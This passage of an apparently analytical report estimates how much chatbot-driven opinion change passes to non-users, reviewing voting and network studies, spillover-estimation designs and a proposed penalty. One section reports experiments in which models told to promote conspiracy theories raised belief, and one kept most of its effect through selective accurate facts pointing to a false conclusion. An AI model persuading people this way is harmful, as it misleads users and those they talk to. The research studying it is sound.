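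People assigned to receive both parts were 0.24 percentage points more likely to vote than people assigned to receive neither (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points. To test whether this was chance, the researchers kept the friendship network fixed and reshuffled who had received the banner 1,000 times. In 99% of the reshuffles, the apparent effect of a friend fell between −0.09 and 0.07 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect of 0.10.

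Dividing the effect on each close friend by the direct effect gives a ratio of about 42% for 2012. The same calculation for 2010, using the direct effect of 0.40 points that Jones and colleagues report, gives 56%. These ratios are close to Nickerson's, but they are imprecise. The 2012 ratio would be 23% if the direct effect was 0.44 points, and more than 300% if it was 0.03 points.

The combined effect on friends was nevertheless larger than the direct effect. People had about five close friends on average, and five times 0.10 is 0.50, roughly twice the direct effect of 0.24. Jones and colleagues estimate that for each person the message directly led to vote, it also led about two of their friends to vote. They attribute 90,000 extra votes to the direct effect and 180,000 to the effect on friends.

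But these friends were not quite equivalent to non-users. Facebook wanted most people to have the same experience on election day, so it assigned 98% of users to see the banner and only 2% to go without it. Nearly everyone whose friends received the banner therefore received it too. The experiment mainly measured how much having one more friend who received the banner affected someone who had already received it. Someone hearing about the election for the first time might respond more strongly to a friend's reminder, or might ignore it without the banner to reinforce it.

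The stories in the news feed are closer to an AI-edited post, because they reached readers without any conversation. Being eligible to see them raised turnout by an estimated 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26, so the effect could be zero. The stories also had no detectable effect on the close friends of people eligible to see them. Jones and colleagues suggest that a story about one friend has little effect when it competes with many other posts about the election.

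That result somewhat supports the view that influence fades, but the stories reported only that a friend had voted, with no argument and no link for finding a polling place. A post that argues for the congestion charge gives readers more to think about, and a writing assistant can affect many posts in the same feed.

### When people pass on an opinion

In *No Need to Watch* (2018), James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested whether partisan television affects people who don't watch it. Some participants saw video clips and then discussed the subject with others who hadn't seen them. *Spreading Partisan Word*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that one subject of the clips was the Keystone XL oil pipeline, and that talking with viewers might affect people's opinions more than watching the programme does.

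If so, the ratio of the second-hand effect to the direct one is above 100%. This need not contradict Nickerson's household experiments, because a member of a discussion group can hear from several people rather than just one housemate. The group may also come up with arguments that weren't in the clip, and its members may feel pressure to agree. The results differed between single-party and mixed groups.

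The researchers also arranged the discussions. A viewer at home might never mention the programme, and friends who heard about it could change the subject. The experiment shows that people can pass on a political opinion in conversation to others who never saw the programme, but the effect in everyday life also depends on how often people have such conversations.

Information can also be lost as people pass it on. In an experiment for *Through the Grapevine*, Taylor Carlson (2019) followed political information from an official report to news articles and then to messages that people wrote about those articles. In a second experiment, some participants read an article and others read only a message about it. Those who read the message learned less on average, but they learned as many facts as the article's readers when the message came from someone who shared their politics and knew more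 about the subject.

This loss could matter a lot for chatbots, which persuade largely by making many factual claims. If the woman remembers only two of those claims at dinner, her brother gets a weaker case than she did. But she has just spent several minutes reading about the congestion charge, so she may now be the better-informed relative he would learn most from. Carlson's experiments measured what people learned, but a listener can adopt a speaker's conclusion while forgetting all the facts behind it.

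### A broadcast that affected places outside its range

Evidence that influence can travel further comes from a much more extreme setting, the Rwandan genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied a radio station that encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, which created a natural experiment. He could compare places that could receive the broadcasts with similar places that could not, much as a designed study compares randomly assigned groups.

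He attributes about 10% of the overall violence to the station. The broadcasts increased militia violence both in villages with reception and in neighbouring villages, and he estimates that these spillovers caused more of it than the direct effects did.

The study is useful here because it measured effects on places that the broadcasts did not reach. But it compares villages, so it does not measure how much of a changed opinion one person passes on to another. Militias can also travel and recruit, so violence can spread to a village without first changing the opinions of the people who live there. The size of this effect is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a chat about a road charge.

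### What AI users would post

Of the AI studies, Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories provide the most evidence on what users pass on. In the last of the four experiments, 1,272 Americans wrote a mock social media post about a theory they were unsure of and rated how likely they would be to share it. They then talked to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory and repeated the writing task. Five language models scored each post's stance, and the researchers checked the scores against human ratings.

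When models argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. The share who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When models were supposed to promote the theory, the results varied by model:

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, on a 100-point scale | Change in share who would post in support, in percentage points |
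|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. The other three models raised belief substantially, but none of the increases in posting was statistically significant, although two came close. Across all the conversations, arguing against a theory had 28 times as much effect on posts as promoting one, but much of that gap comes from GPT-5.2's refusals. A fairer comparison includes only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and there arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect as promoting one.

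People who had come to believe a theory were reluctant to say so in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants were more cautious about sharing something that might be false, and cite earlier research showing that sharing false content can damage a person's reputation. Sharing an opinion about a congestion charge carries less of this risk, so users might talk more freely about changing their minds in either direction. But a new supporter of the charge may also keep quiet in a neighbourhood where everybody drives.

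Changes in what participants would post were only loosely related to changes in what they believed, with a correlation of 0.41 when models promoted a theory and 0.34 when they argued against it. The difference in sharing between the two instructions was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. Some people evidently changed what they would say in public without changing their minds, so a designer who tracked only users' beliefs would misjudge what those users passed on to others.

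These were mock posts, because the researchers did not want to cause people to publish conspiracy theories. Nobody read them, and a reader might have dismissed them. Participants also chose privately whether to share, whereas someone at a family dinner may have to answer a direct question.

In an earlier experiment in the same set, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be accurate when arguing for or against a theory. When it argued for a theory, the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, and the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its arguments against a theory remained about as effective as before.

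Part of this improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect by selecting accurate facts that suggested the wrong conclusion. The experiment with the safeguard didn't include the writing task, so the safeguard's effect on what users share is unknown. A selective but accurate argument may be harder for the next listener to challenge, because checking each fact would show it to be true.

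### How AI users talk to other people

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* describes an experiment closer to a dinner-table conversation. In it, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment, first with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and then with a human. One version of the chatbot always opposed the participant's view, another always reinforced it, and a third gave arguments for both sides.

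The opposing chatbot led 59% of participants to change their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the reinforcing one. But its users disagreed with their human partner only slightly more often than the other groups did, in 14% of exchanges compared with 11% and 12%. The groups differed more in how often they agreed with their partner, which was 49% of exchanges for users of the reinforcing chatbot and 31% for users of the opposing one.

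The statistical test behind this comparison treated 502 exchanges as independent, although they came from only 83 people. One very agreeable person contributes several exchanges, so the test understates the uncertainty.

If the result holds up, a chatbot that flatters its users may lead them to pass on less of their opinions, because people who readily agree with others defend their own views less. The experiment could not test this, since the human partner worked for the researchers and followed a script, first disagreeing with the participant and then gradually moving towards a consensus. Nobody measured whether the partner's own opinion changed, and such a measurement would have meant little because of the script.

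AI can also affect who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, 711 people discussed controversial topics in small online groups and could move between groups after each round. Some received suggested messages based only on their own position, and segregation by opinion stayed about the same. Others received suggestions that were also based on the rest of the group's opinions. Their conversations became more positive, and groups with mixed opinions were more likely to stay together.

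Mixed groups give people more opportunity to influence someone who disagrees with them, but don't guarantee that they will. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which AI-suggested rephrasing made political conversations more pleasant without systematically shifting participants' positions on the policy.

### Statements passed through mixed groups

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) followed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease as participants passed them on over eight rounds. Each position in a five-by-five grid started with one statement. In each round, a participant at each position read the statements from the neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would be most likely to accept, and rewrote it. A new participant then took over the position for the next round.

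The researchers ran one grid with humans only and one in which half the participants were copies of the model Grok-4-Fast. They ran the equivalent AI-only grid 21 times. They coded each final statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of these codes. Polarisation was 0.45 in the human grid, 0.20 in the mixed grid and 0.36 on average in the AI-only grids. In the mixed grid, statements denying the link between red meat and disease disappeared.

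Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary. Their interval for the AI-only average, from 0.22 to 0.49, implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across individual runs. If human and mixed grids vary as much from run to run, a gap of 0.25 between one human grid and one mixed grid could easily be due to chance.

The task also differs from passing on an opinion. Participants wrote what they thought the group would accept, not what they themselves believed, and each person took part only once. A participant could rewrite a statement in favour of eating less meat and remain unconvinced. The method could measure how much of a changed opinion people pass on if participants also gave their own opinions before and after reading their neighbours' statements, and the researchers compared participants who had an AI neighbour with those whose neighbours were all human.

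### Users who speak up without changing their minds

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured what people did after a conversation with an AI. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, the conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Participants could also donate money, and in the first experiment they could raise more by clicking a button repeatedly. The main results don't measure whether participants shared the petition or asked others to sign it.

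The study is still relevant to how much people pass on, because telling a friend about a petition is an action, as signing it is. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. If talking to friends works like signing, the version that changes a user's opinion most may not be the one that gets her to argue for it.

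The two effects also occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. A chatbot might therefore prompt a committed supporter of the congestion charge to raise it with her brother without changing her own opinion. His opinion could then shift, even though multiplying her change of opinion by a pass-on rate would give zero, as with AI-edited posts.

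### The measurement that is missing

None of the AI experiments described here randomly gave some people access to a persuasive AI and then surveyed their contacts who had no access. Nickerson's design would adapt well to this. Researchers could recruit people who each name a close contact who doesn't use AI. Half would discuss the congestion charge with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half would discuss recycling. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask the contacts about the charge, preferably in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot. Dividing the difference in support between the two groups of contacts by the difference between the two groups of recruits would give a ratio comparable to Nickerson's 60%.

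The study would be feasible if the conversation had a strong direct effect on recruits. Suppose it moves their opinions by 9 points, and opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on contacts, researchers would need about 340 contacts in each group if contacts' opinions move 60% as much as recruits' do, 1,900 if they move 25% as much, and 12,000 if they move 10% as much. Measuring contacts' opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers, but it might also alert them to the subject.

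The same approach is very unlikely to work for an effect as weak as that of Kalla's covert chatbot. At a ratio of 25%, each group would need more than 200,000 contacts.

Such an experiment should also ask recruits whether they mentioned the subject, to whom, and what they said. A small effect on their contacts could mean that recruits stayed silent, or that they spoke but convinced no one. These two cases need different remedies, because a company can influence whether its chatbot encourages people to share an answer but has little control over how their contacts respond.

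### What range is plausible

The usable ratios all come from studies of voting, and none of them involved AI.

| Study | Contact | Direct effect, in percentage points | Effect on each contact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickerson | Housemate | 9.8 | 6.0 | about 60% |
| *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* | Close friend on Facebook | 0.40 | 0.22 | about 56% |
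| Jones and colleagues | Close friend on Facebook | 0.24 | 0.10 | about 42% |

A reasonable working range for the share of a changed opinion that an AI user passes on to one close contact is zero to about 60%. The upper end assumes that people pass on a political opinion as readily as they pass on the habit of voting. It is probably too high, because people resist new opinions more than they resist voting, arguments lose detail in the retelling, and the voting ratios include prompts from people who would have voted anyway. The lower end is zero because no AI experiment described here has shown any second-hand change of opinion. For distant online contacts, the Facebook results suggest a figure near zero.

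A single ratio won't cover every case. A non-user who hears from several users at once may shift more than 60% as far as any one of them did, as the experiment on partisan television suggests. A non-user who finds a user's new opinion too extreme may shift the other way.

Delay reduces the effect further. The Facebook experiments measured voting on the same day as the message, but only about a third of a chatbot's effect on its user may remain after a month. If the woman doesn't see her brother for a month and then passes on 60% of what is left, his opinion shifts by about 20% as much as hers originally did.

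If each of the 7,000 non-users in the town of 10,000 has one close contact among the 3,000 chatbot users, and the pass-on rate is 60%, non-users account for 58% of the total shift in opinion. If only one non-user in five has such a contact, and the others are unaffected, the non-users' share falls to 22%. The 25% rate in the original example is within the range, but no experiment supports it over the other rates.

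## Whether effects on unobserved people can be estimated

The voting experiments could measure what people pass on because researchers chose at random whom to contact. An AI company could more easily survey its users' friends, or read the friends' public posts, and check whether their opinions follow the users', but this can't show how much of the resemblance is due to influence. Randomly assigning access to the AI system solves that problem, but the comparison is still distorted because people without the system hear from people who have it.

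### Why friends' opinions move together

Friends may think alike because one influenced the other, because their similarity drew them together (which sociologists call homophily), or because they live in the same surroundings and react to the same events.

Suppose half a town cycles to work, and a new cycle lane raises cyclists' support for the congestion charge by 4 points this year and another 4 next year. Nobody else's opinion changes, and nobody discusses the subject. Four out of five friendships are between two cyclists or two non-cyclists. Among people whose friend's support rose this year, 80% are cyclists, so their own support rises by an average of 3.2 points next year. Among everyone else, the average rise is 0.8 points. The gap of 2.4 points is 60% of the friend's 4-point change, so an analyst who attributed it to influence would estimate that 60% of a change in opinion passes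 between friends, when in fact none does.

In a well-known attempt to overcome this difficulty, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948, to reconstruct a network of 12,067 people over 32 years. They first found that obese people formed clusters, as they recount in *Estimating Peer Effects on Health in Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2008). In later papers they reported similar patterns for smoking, happiness and loneliness, often extending to a friend's friend's friend.

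Christakis and Fowler (2011) review the methods behind these claims in *Social Contagion Theory*. To test whether a trait clusters in a network, they reshuffled it among the members, much as the Facebook voting study reshuffled its banner. This test rules out chance, but not shared surroundings or homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people. They then predicted each person's current state from that person's earlier state and a friend's current and earlier states. The earlier states are meant to control for any similarity that existed when the friendship began.

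They added two checks for shared surroundings. The first used the fact that friendship can be one-sided. If a new fast-food restaurant makes two friends gain weight, the association should be equally strong whichever of them named the other as a friend. Instead, it was generally strongest between mutual friends and weakest when only the other person had named the friendship. The second check compared friends who lived at different distances. For obesity, a friend hundreds of miles away appeared to matter about as much as one next door. For happiness, only nearby friends appeared to matter, which fits face-to-face influence but also a shared neighbourhood.

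Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, argued that the conclusions did not follow from the statistics, and that the studies even contained some evidence against transmission. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied standard network methods to traits that friends are unlikely to give each other, using data on American adolescents. Apparent effects for acne and headaches shrank towards zero once the analysis allowed for differences between schools, according to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*

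Christakis and Fowler reply that the acne and headache effects were small and not statistically significant at the usual level. They add that such traits might spread a little, since the adolescents reported them themselves and a teenager whose friend complains of headaches may find it easier to complain too. They also cite a sensitivity analysis by Tyler VanderWeele, who calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away each result. He found the results for obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, while the effects for acne, height and headaches were easy to explain away.

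Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, made a more general objection. They proved that if an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and what people later do, observation alone can't separate influence from similarity. Applied to the congestion charge, with concern about air quality as the unrecorded trait, the argument has three steps:

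1. A woman's opinion last month is a clue to how much she cares about air quality.
2. Friends tend to share such concerns, so it is also a clue to how much her friend cares.
3. His concern affects his opinion this month.

Her earlier opinion therefore predicts his later one even if they have never talked about the charge. Controlling for his own earlier opinion doesn't fix this, because one noisy answer only partly measures his concern. Assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't help either. Shalizi and Thomas also simulated a network with no influence in which the one-sided friendship test still gave a positive result. The test can fail when both the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them and the trait affects outcomes differently at different levels. Christakis and Fowler accept the logic but doubt that real networks meet both conditions to a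 large extent.

The proof does not apply if researchers record every trait that affects the opinion, or every trait that affects friendship. Researchers can also compare a person's contact with another who is just as similar to the person but can no longer influence them. Shalizi and Thomas credit this approach to Felix Elwert and Christakis. One study used it to compare men's current wives with their ex-wives. Any association between a man and his ex-wife measures similarity, and any additional association with his current wife is presumably due to influence.

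The dispute matters more for opinions about a road charge than for obesity. Friends read the same news, and political views affect who becomes friends. People who use chatbots also differ from people who don't, in ways that their friends probably share. If a company found that its users' friends had moved towards the charge, it would learn very little about its chatbot's effect on them.

### What an ordinary experiment misses

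Suppose instead that a company gives a randomly chosen half of a town's residents access to a chatbot. Because the choice is random, the two halves start out alike in their interests, friends and surroundings.

Statisticians describe what such an experiment measures using potential outcomes. The list z records who has access, with a 1 for each person who does and a 0 for each person who doesn't. Yᵢ(z) is the opinion person i would hold under that list. Researchers see only the outcomes for the list they actually used. The no-interference assumption is that person i's opinion depends only on i's own entry in the list. Each person then has just two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), and the difference in average opinion between the two halves of the town estimates the average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

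Spillover breaks this assumption. The quantity of interest is then

(1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0) ],

the average difference between everyone having access and nobody having it, as Peng, Ye and Zheng (2025), in *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments*, define it.

If access raises a person's own support by 4 points, and the talk it generates raises everyone's support by 1 point when half the town has access, then people with access gain 5 points and people without it gain 1. The experiment gives an estimate of 4 points, because the extra point appears in both groups and cancels out. If spillover grows in proportion to the share of people with access, it would reach 2 points at full rollout, for a true total effect of 6 points.

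| Share with access | Shift in people with access | Shift in people without | Difference between them | Average shift in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6 | – | – | 6 |

The difference is 4 in every row where it exists, so a larger experiment of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. A before-and-after survey would include the extra point, but also the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Full rollout also can't show the effect on non-users, since it leaves none. The relevant figure for them is the shift among people without access when the chatbot reaches the share of people it actually reaches.

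The error can be large in practice. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe two parallel experiments at their company, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Both tested the same new features, which were meant to make people share more videos. Sharing rose by 7.8% relative to the control group when the company randomised individual users, and by 26.6% when it randomised clusters of users who interact with one another. Min and colleagues attribute the gap to spillover: users with the new features sent videos to users in the control group, who then shared more themselves. Video sharing spreads far more easily than a political opinion, so the ratio of these two figures can't be used to estimate spillover from a chatbot.

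### Varying the share of people with access

One remedy is to randomise twice. In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a framework for such two-stage designs, with vaccines as the main motivation, since a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. Applied to a chatbot, the design works as follows:

1. Researchers choose many separate towns and randomly assign each one a share of residents who will get access, such as 0%, 20% or 80%.
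2. Within each town, they pick at random which residents make up that share.
3. They compare people without access in one kind of town with people without access in another.

With the numbers in the table, people without access would have shifted by 0.4 points in the 20% towns and 1.6 points in the 80% towns. The 1.2-point difference is entirely spillover, because none of these people has used the chatbot. The 0% towns provide the baseline that per-user methods lack.

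The design assumes that people in different towns don't influence one another, which is more plausible for villages in a vaccine trial than for towns that share a social network. If residents of the 0% towns read posts by users elsewhere, their opinions shift too, and the estimate comes out too low. Researchers also have to guess what happens at percentages they didn't test. If people change their minds only after several of their contacts have, the 0% and 20% towns could look identical while opinion in a 60% town shifts completely.

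An AI company can't create a town where no one uses AI, because residents can still use its rivals' chatbots. It could still randomise something it controls, such as a new version of its model or a writing feature. This would measure the spillover from that change, not from AI use as a whole.

### Assigning whole clusters

Cluster randomization gives AI access to everyone in some clusters and nobody in others. If each person's contacts all belong to that person's own cluster, comparing the two sets of clusters gives the full 6 points.

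Ties that cross clusters pull the estimate back towards 4. Suppose that half the clusters get access, and that spillover depends on the share of a person's contacts who have it. If a fraction c of everyone's contacts are outside their own cluster, the comparison gives

4 + 2(1 − c).

If a fifth of contacts are outside the cluster (c = 20%), the result is 5.6 points. At Kuaishou, an algorithm divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, but only 44.7% of sharing took place within them. If c were 55% in the example, the result would be 4.9 points, so the clusters would recover less than half of the missing 2 points.

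Min and colleagues also give a more favourable figure. Of the shares between participants in the experiment, 90% stayed in the sender's own group, compared with 50% when the company randomised individuals. But the experiment covered only 2% of users, so most recipients of shares sent to other clusters were probably outside it. Those recipients didn't have the new features and couldn't fully return the effect, so even the 26.6% may be lower than the effect of a launch to everyone.

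Larger clusters cut fewer ties between people but leave fewer clusters to compare, and the experiment's precision depends mainly on the number of clusters. Peng and colleagues worked out the best cluster size for a simple network in which people sit in a ring and know only those near them. At that size, the typical error shrinks with the cube root of the population, so halving it takes eight times as many people, compared with four times as many in an ordinary experiment.

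### Using a map of who knows whom

Researchers who know the network can randomise individuals and account for spillover in the analysis. Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii's 2017 approach uses an exposure mapping, a rule that picks out the few facts about who has AI access that matter for each person. A simple mapping groups people by whether they have access and whether at least one of their contacts does. Researchers can then estimate the spillover by comparing the two groups without access.

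Directly comparing people who know a user with people who don't would be biased, because the two groups differ in how many contacts they have. If half the town has access, someone with one contact has a 50% chance of knowing a user, while someone with ten has a 99.9% chance, so the people who know no users are mostly those with few contacts. Researchers correct for this by weighting each person by one divided by their probability of ending up in their group. This can make the estimate very noisy, because a person with ten contacts and no users among them gets a weight of 1,024.

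The mapping also has to be right. If it takes two persuaded friends to change someone's mind, grouping people by whether at least one contact has access mixes those who had enough such contacts with those who didn't. An analyst could instead compare only people whose contacts all have access with people whose contacts all lack it. But in an experiment on 20,000 people with ten contacts each, only about ten people would have access along with all their contacts, and about ten would lack it along with all of theirs.

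Peng and colleagues propose a middle way, which is to add each person's outcome to the outcomes of all their contacts, then compare these sums between people with and without access. In the example, a woman's access raises her own support by 4 points. If she has ten contacts, each of whom has ten contacts, it also raises each contact's support by 0.2 points, or 2 points in total, so the comparison gives 6. This estimate is accurate when contacts' influences simply add together, and the error is small when they nearly do, but it would be unreliable if influence took effect only above a strict threshold.

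The method assumes that effects reach only direct contacts, so it leaves out any effect on a colleague of the woman's brother. It also requires a map of who is in contact with whom, and a platform's map of followers and messages doesn't include conversations at family dinners.

Knowing who has access may not be enough either, because spillover also depends on how strongly each treated contact responded (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026, *Spillover Effects under Network Interference When Neighbours' Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*). If two friends both talked to a chatbot, but one shifted by 15 points and the other didn't shift at all, they have very different things to say afterwards.

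One study simulated spillover on networks of 100 people and trained a neural network to predict it. Given each person's true response, the model's error was about 14% of the total spillover. When responses varied most in ways that people's recorded characteristics couldn't explain, estimating responses from those characteristics raised the error to 52%, compared with 46% when responses were left out. In that case, no method using only recorded characteristics, the network and who was treated could have reduced the error below 41%. Measuring responses directly in a pilot, before any spillover reached people, cut the error to 19%.

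The researchers generated the outcomes behind these figures with their own model, even for the real social networks. The practical advice is still sound for chatbots, because a company can ask users for their opinion immediately after a conversation. Asking users this way would miss influence through AI-edited posts.

### Methods that need no map

Researchers who don't know the network of who talks to whom can use repeated measurements instead. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) traces this approach to Yu and colleagues, among others, who published a version in 2022. In its simplest form, researchers measure the average opinion before anyone has access, give access to a random share of people, measure again, and divide the change by that share. In the example, the average rises by 3 points when half the town has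 access, so the estimate is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6 points.

The calculation assumes that influences add up and that opinion would not otherwise have changed. If a news story raises everyone's support by 1 point between the two surveys, the change is 4 points and the estimate becomes 8. Dividing by the share magnifies such errors, most of all when few people get access.

In causal message passing, which Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati introduced in 2024, researchers track a population over many rounds. They raise the share of people with access to the AI in stages and fit an equation for how each round's average opinion depends on the current share, the previous average and the product of the two. They then use the equation to project opinion over time if everyone had access and if nobody did. Suppose the average shift in opinion each week is half of last week's plus 3 points times the share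 with access. With full access, the shift is 3 points in the first week, 4.5 in the second and 5.25 in the third, and it eventually settles at 6.

The theory assumes a large population in which each person's influence on any other is tiny and varies at random. That may be reasonable for a feed full of strangers' posts, but it poorly describes a man who hears about the congestion charge mainly from his sister. Overman and colleagues cite a 2026 study that used real experiments to compare the method with others that do use a network map.

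### When humans and AI accounts look alike

Some accounts on an online network are AI systems, which further complicates estimating the effect on people. Overman and colleagues extend causal message passing to platforms that can't tell which accounts are human. They assume the platform can assign each account a probability of being human, for example with a bot detector. They then group accounts so that the groups differ in their expected proportion of humans and in how much treatment they received. By comparing how the groups' averages change over time, they can estimate what would happen in a group made up entirely of humans.

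The new method was tested on a simulated dating platform with 200 accounts, half of them bots. A post about a couple who had met through the platform raised the humans' engagement by 0.505 actions per round and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average effect over all accounts was only 0.043. Methods that don't distinguish humans from bots found an effect near zero. With a moderately accurate bot detector, the new method was off by 0.037 on average, but with the most accurate detector it ended up 0.159 too low.

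The simulated humans and the bots were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different settings. Their instructions said that the humans found success stories motivating and the bots found them naive, so the opposite reactions were built in. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a known effect when the two types differ sharply, but not whether real people and bots react this way.

In principle, a platform could adapt the idea to non-users. It may not know which members use a writing assistant, but it could estimate the probability that each one does and look for the effect on a group of non-users. The estimate would still cover only people with an account on the platform.

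### How many people it takes

Spillover is usually smaller than the direct effect, so measuring it takes more people. For two groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of opinions. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a standard error of 0.25 points requires 20,000 people in each group. That gives a margin of error of about half a point either way and an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of 0.7 points.

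These figures are calculated as if people's opinions were independent, but neighbours' opinions resemble each other. If researchers randomise clusters and survey m people in each, they must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between clusters. The table uses an assumed ρ of 2% and keeps the standard error at 0.25.

| People surveyed per cluster | Clusters in each group | People in each group |
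|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,360 | 23,600 |
| 100 | 596 | 59,600 |
| 1,000 | about 420 | about 420,000 |

The researchers need at least about 400 clusters per group, however many people they survey in each cluster. Few countries have 800 towns separate enough to serve as clusters for two groups.

An experiment needs fewer people if it can adjust for earlier measurements of the same people. If their opinions before and after the experiment have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and 7,200 people per group give as precise an estimate as 20,000 would without it. Kuaishou's analysts removed 94% of the variance in one measure of how many users kept returning to the app, which narrowed the 95% interval for the change from (−0.32%, 0.66%) to (0.001%, 0.24%). They could do this because the company logs its users' behaviour every day, but nobody has a daily record of non-users'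 opinions about a road charge.

A company that can't afford a precise estimate could first test whether there is any spillover. In *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025) train two machine-learning models to predict people's outcomes, one with information about the treatment and one without. If the information improves predictions more than it does under randomly redrawn assignments, they conclude that the treatment had an effect. The test's false-alarm rate is correct for any sample size and any choice of models. They also extend the approach to spillover. The test can justify paying for a larger study, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

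### People the system never logs

A polling company can phone a chatbot user's brother even though the chatbot has no record of him. AI systems inevitably lack data on non-users, but researchers can choose to spend the money and effort to survey them.

Medical researchers have also had to choose whether to measure effects on people outside their studies. *Social networks and collateral health effects* (Christakis, 2004) argued that the full impact of a treatment is the sum of its effects on the patient and on the people connected to the patient. Trials that examine only patients miss the effects on these other people, who are usually easy to find.

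To avoid losing touch with participants, the Framingham study's staff asked each of them to name a close friend who would know where they were. Many of these friends were also participants, so Christakis and Fowler could follow their health over the years. The study hadn't examined the other friends, so Christakis and Fowler knew little more about them than their addresses and whether they were still alive.

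Researchers can ask people directly to name their contacts. When Christakis and Fowler asked a representative sample of 2,900 Americans whom they spent free time with and whom they discussed important matters with, people named 4.4 contacts on average. A company could ask a sample of its users the same questions and have an independent pollster interview the contacts. Some users will object to giving a chatbot's maker their contacts' phone numbers. The people users name will also be closer to them than most of the people they influence.

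Two-stage and cluster designs don't require researchers to know which users each person spoke to. A random sample of residents without access in each town is enough to estimate the average effect on all such residents.

However researchers find non-users, some will refuse to take part. Suppose 40% of sampled non-users respond, and spillover has raised their support by an average of 1 point. If those who refused could have shifted by anything from 0 to 2 points, the average shift for all non-users is between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

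## How a penalty could count people it never observes

An estimate of spillover affects what an AI system does only if designers turn it into a penalty or a limit. They could multiply each user's shift in opinion by that user's influence on others, penalize the system for the average spillover that surveys find, or cap the shift it may cause in any one user. Only the survey-based penalty requires asking non-users what they think.

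### Weighting each user's shift by influence

If a chatbot moves a user's opinion by d points once, DeGroot's averaging model predicts that everyone will eventually settle s × d points higher, where s is the user's influence weight. Across a population of N people, that adds up to N × s × d person-points. A penalty that charges for this total is

β Σⱼ N·sⱼ·|dⱼ|,

where the sum runs over users and β sets the weight of the penalty. The formula follows directly from DeGroot's rule, but it is a derivation, not a published method. It covers non-users because N includes them and because the influence weights depend on whom they listen to. The absolute value stops the system from offsetting a shift towards the congestion charge in one user with a shift against it in another.

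In the four-person network centred on A, she has an influence weight of 1/2 and a multiplier of 2, while the other three each have a weight of 1/6 and a multiplier of 0.67. The system is therefore penalised three times as much for shifting A's opinion as for shifting B's by the same amount.

Weighting users doesn't change the expected penalty if they are a random sample of the population. In the town where a chatbot shifts 3,000 users by 2 points each, the expected penalty stays at about 6,000 person-points. The earlier total of 9,500 was higher because it assumed users keep their whole shift while passing part of it on. These multipliers are too low if users keep returning to the chatbot and don't drift back towards their friends' opinions.

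Stubbornness changes the multipliers. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, if the conversation changes users' starting opinions, the multiplier for user j is the sum of column j in

(I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹Λ.

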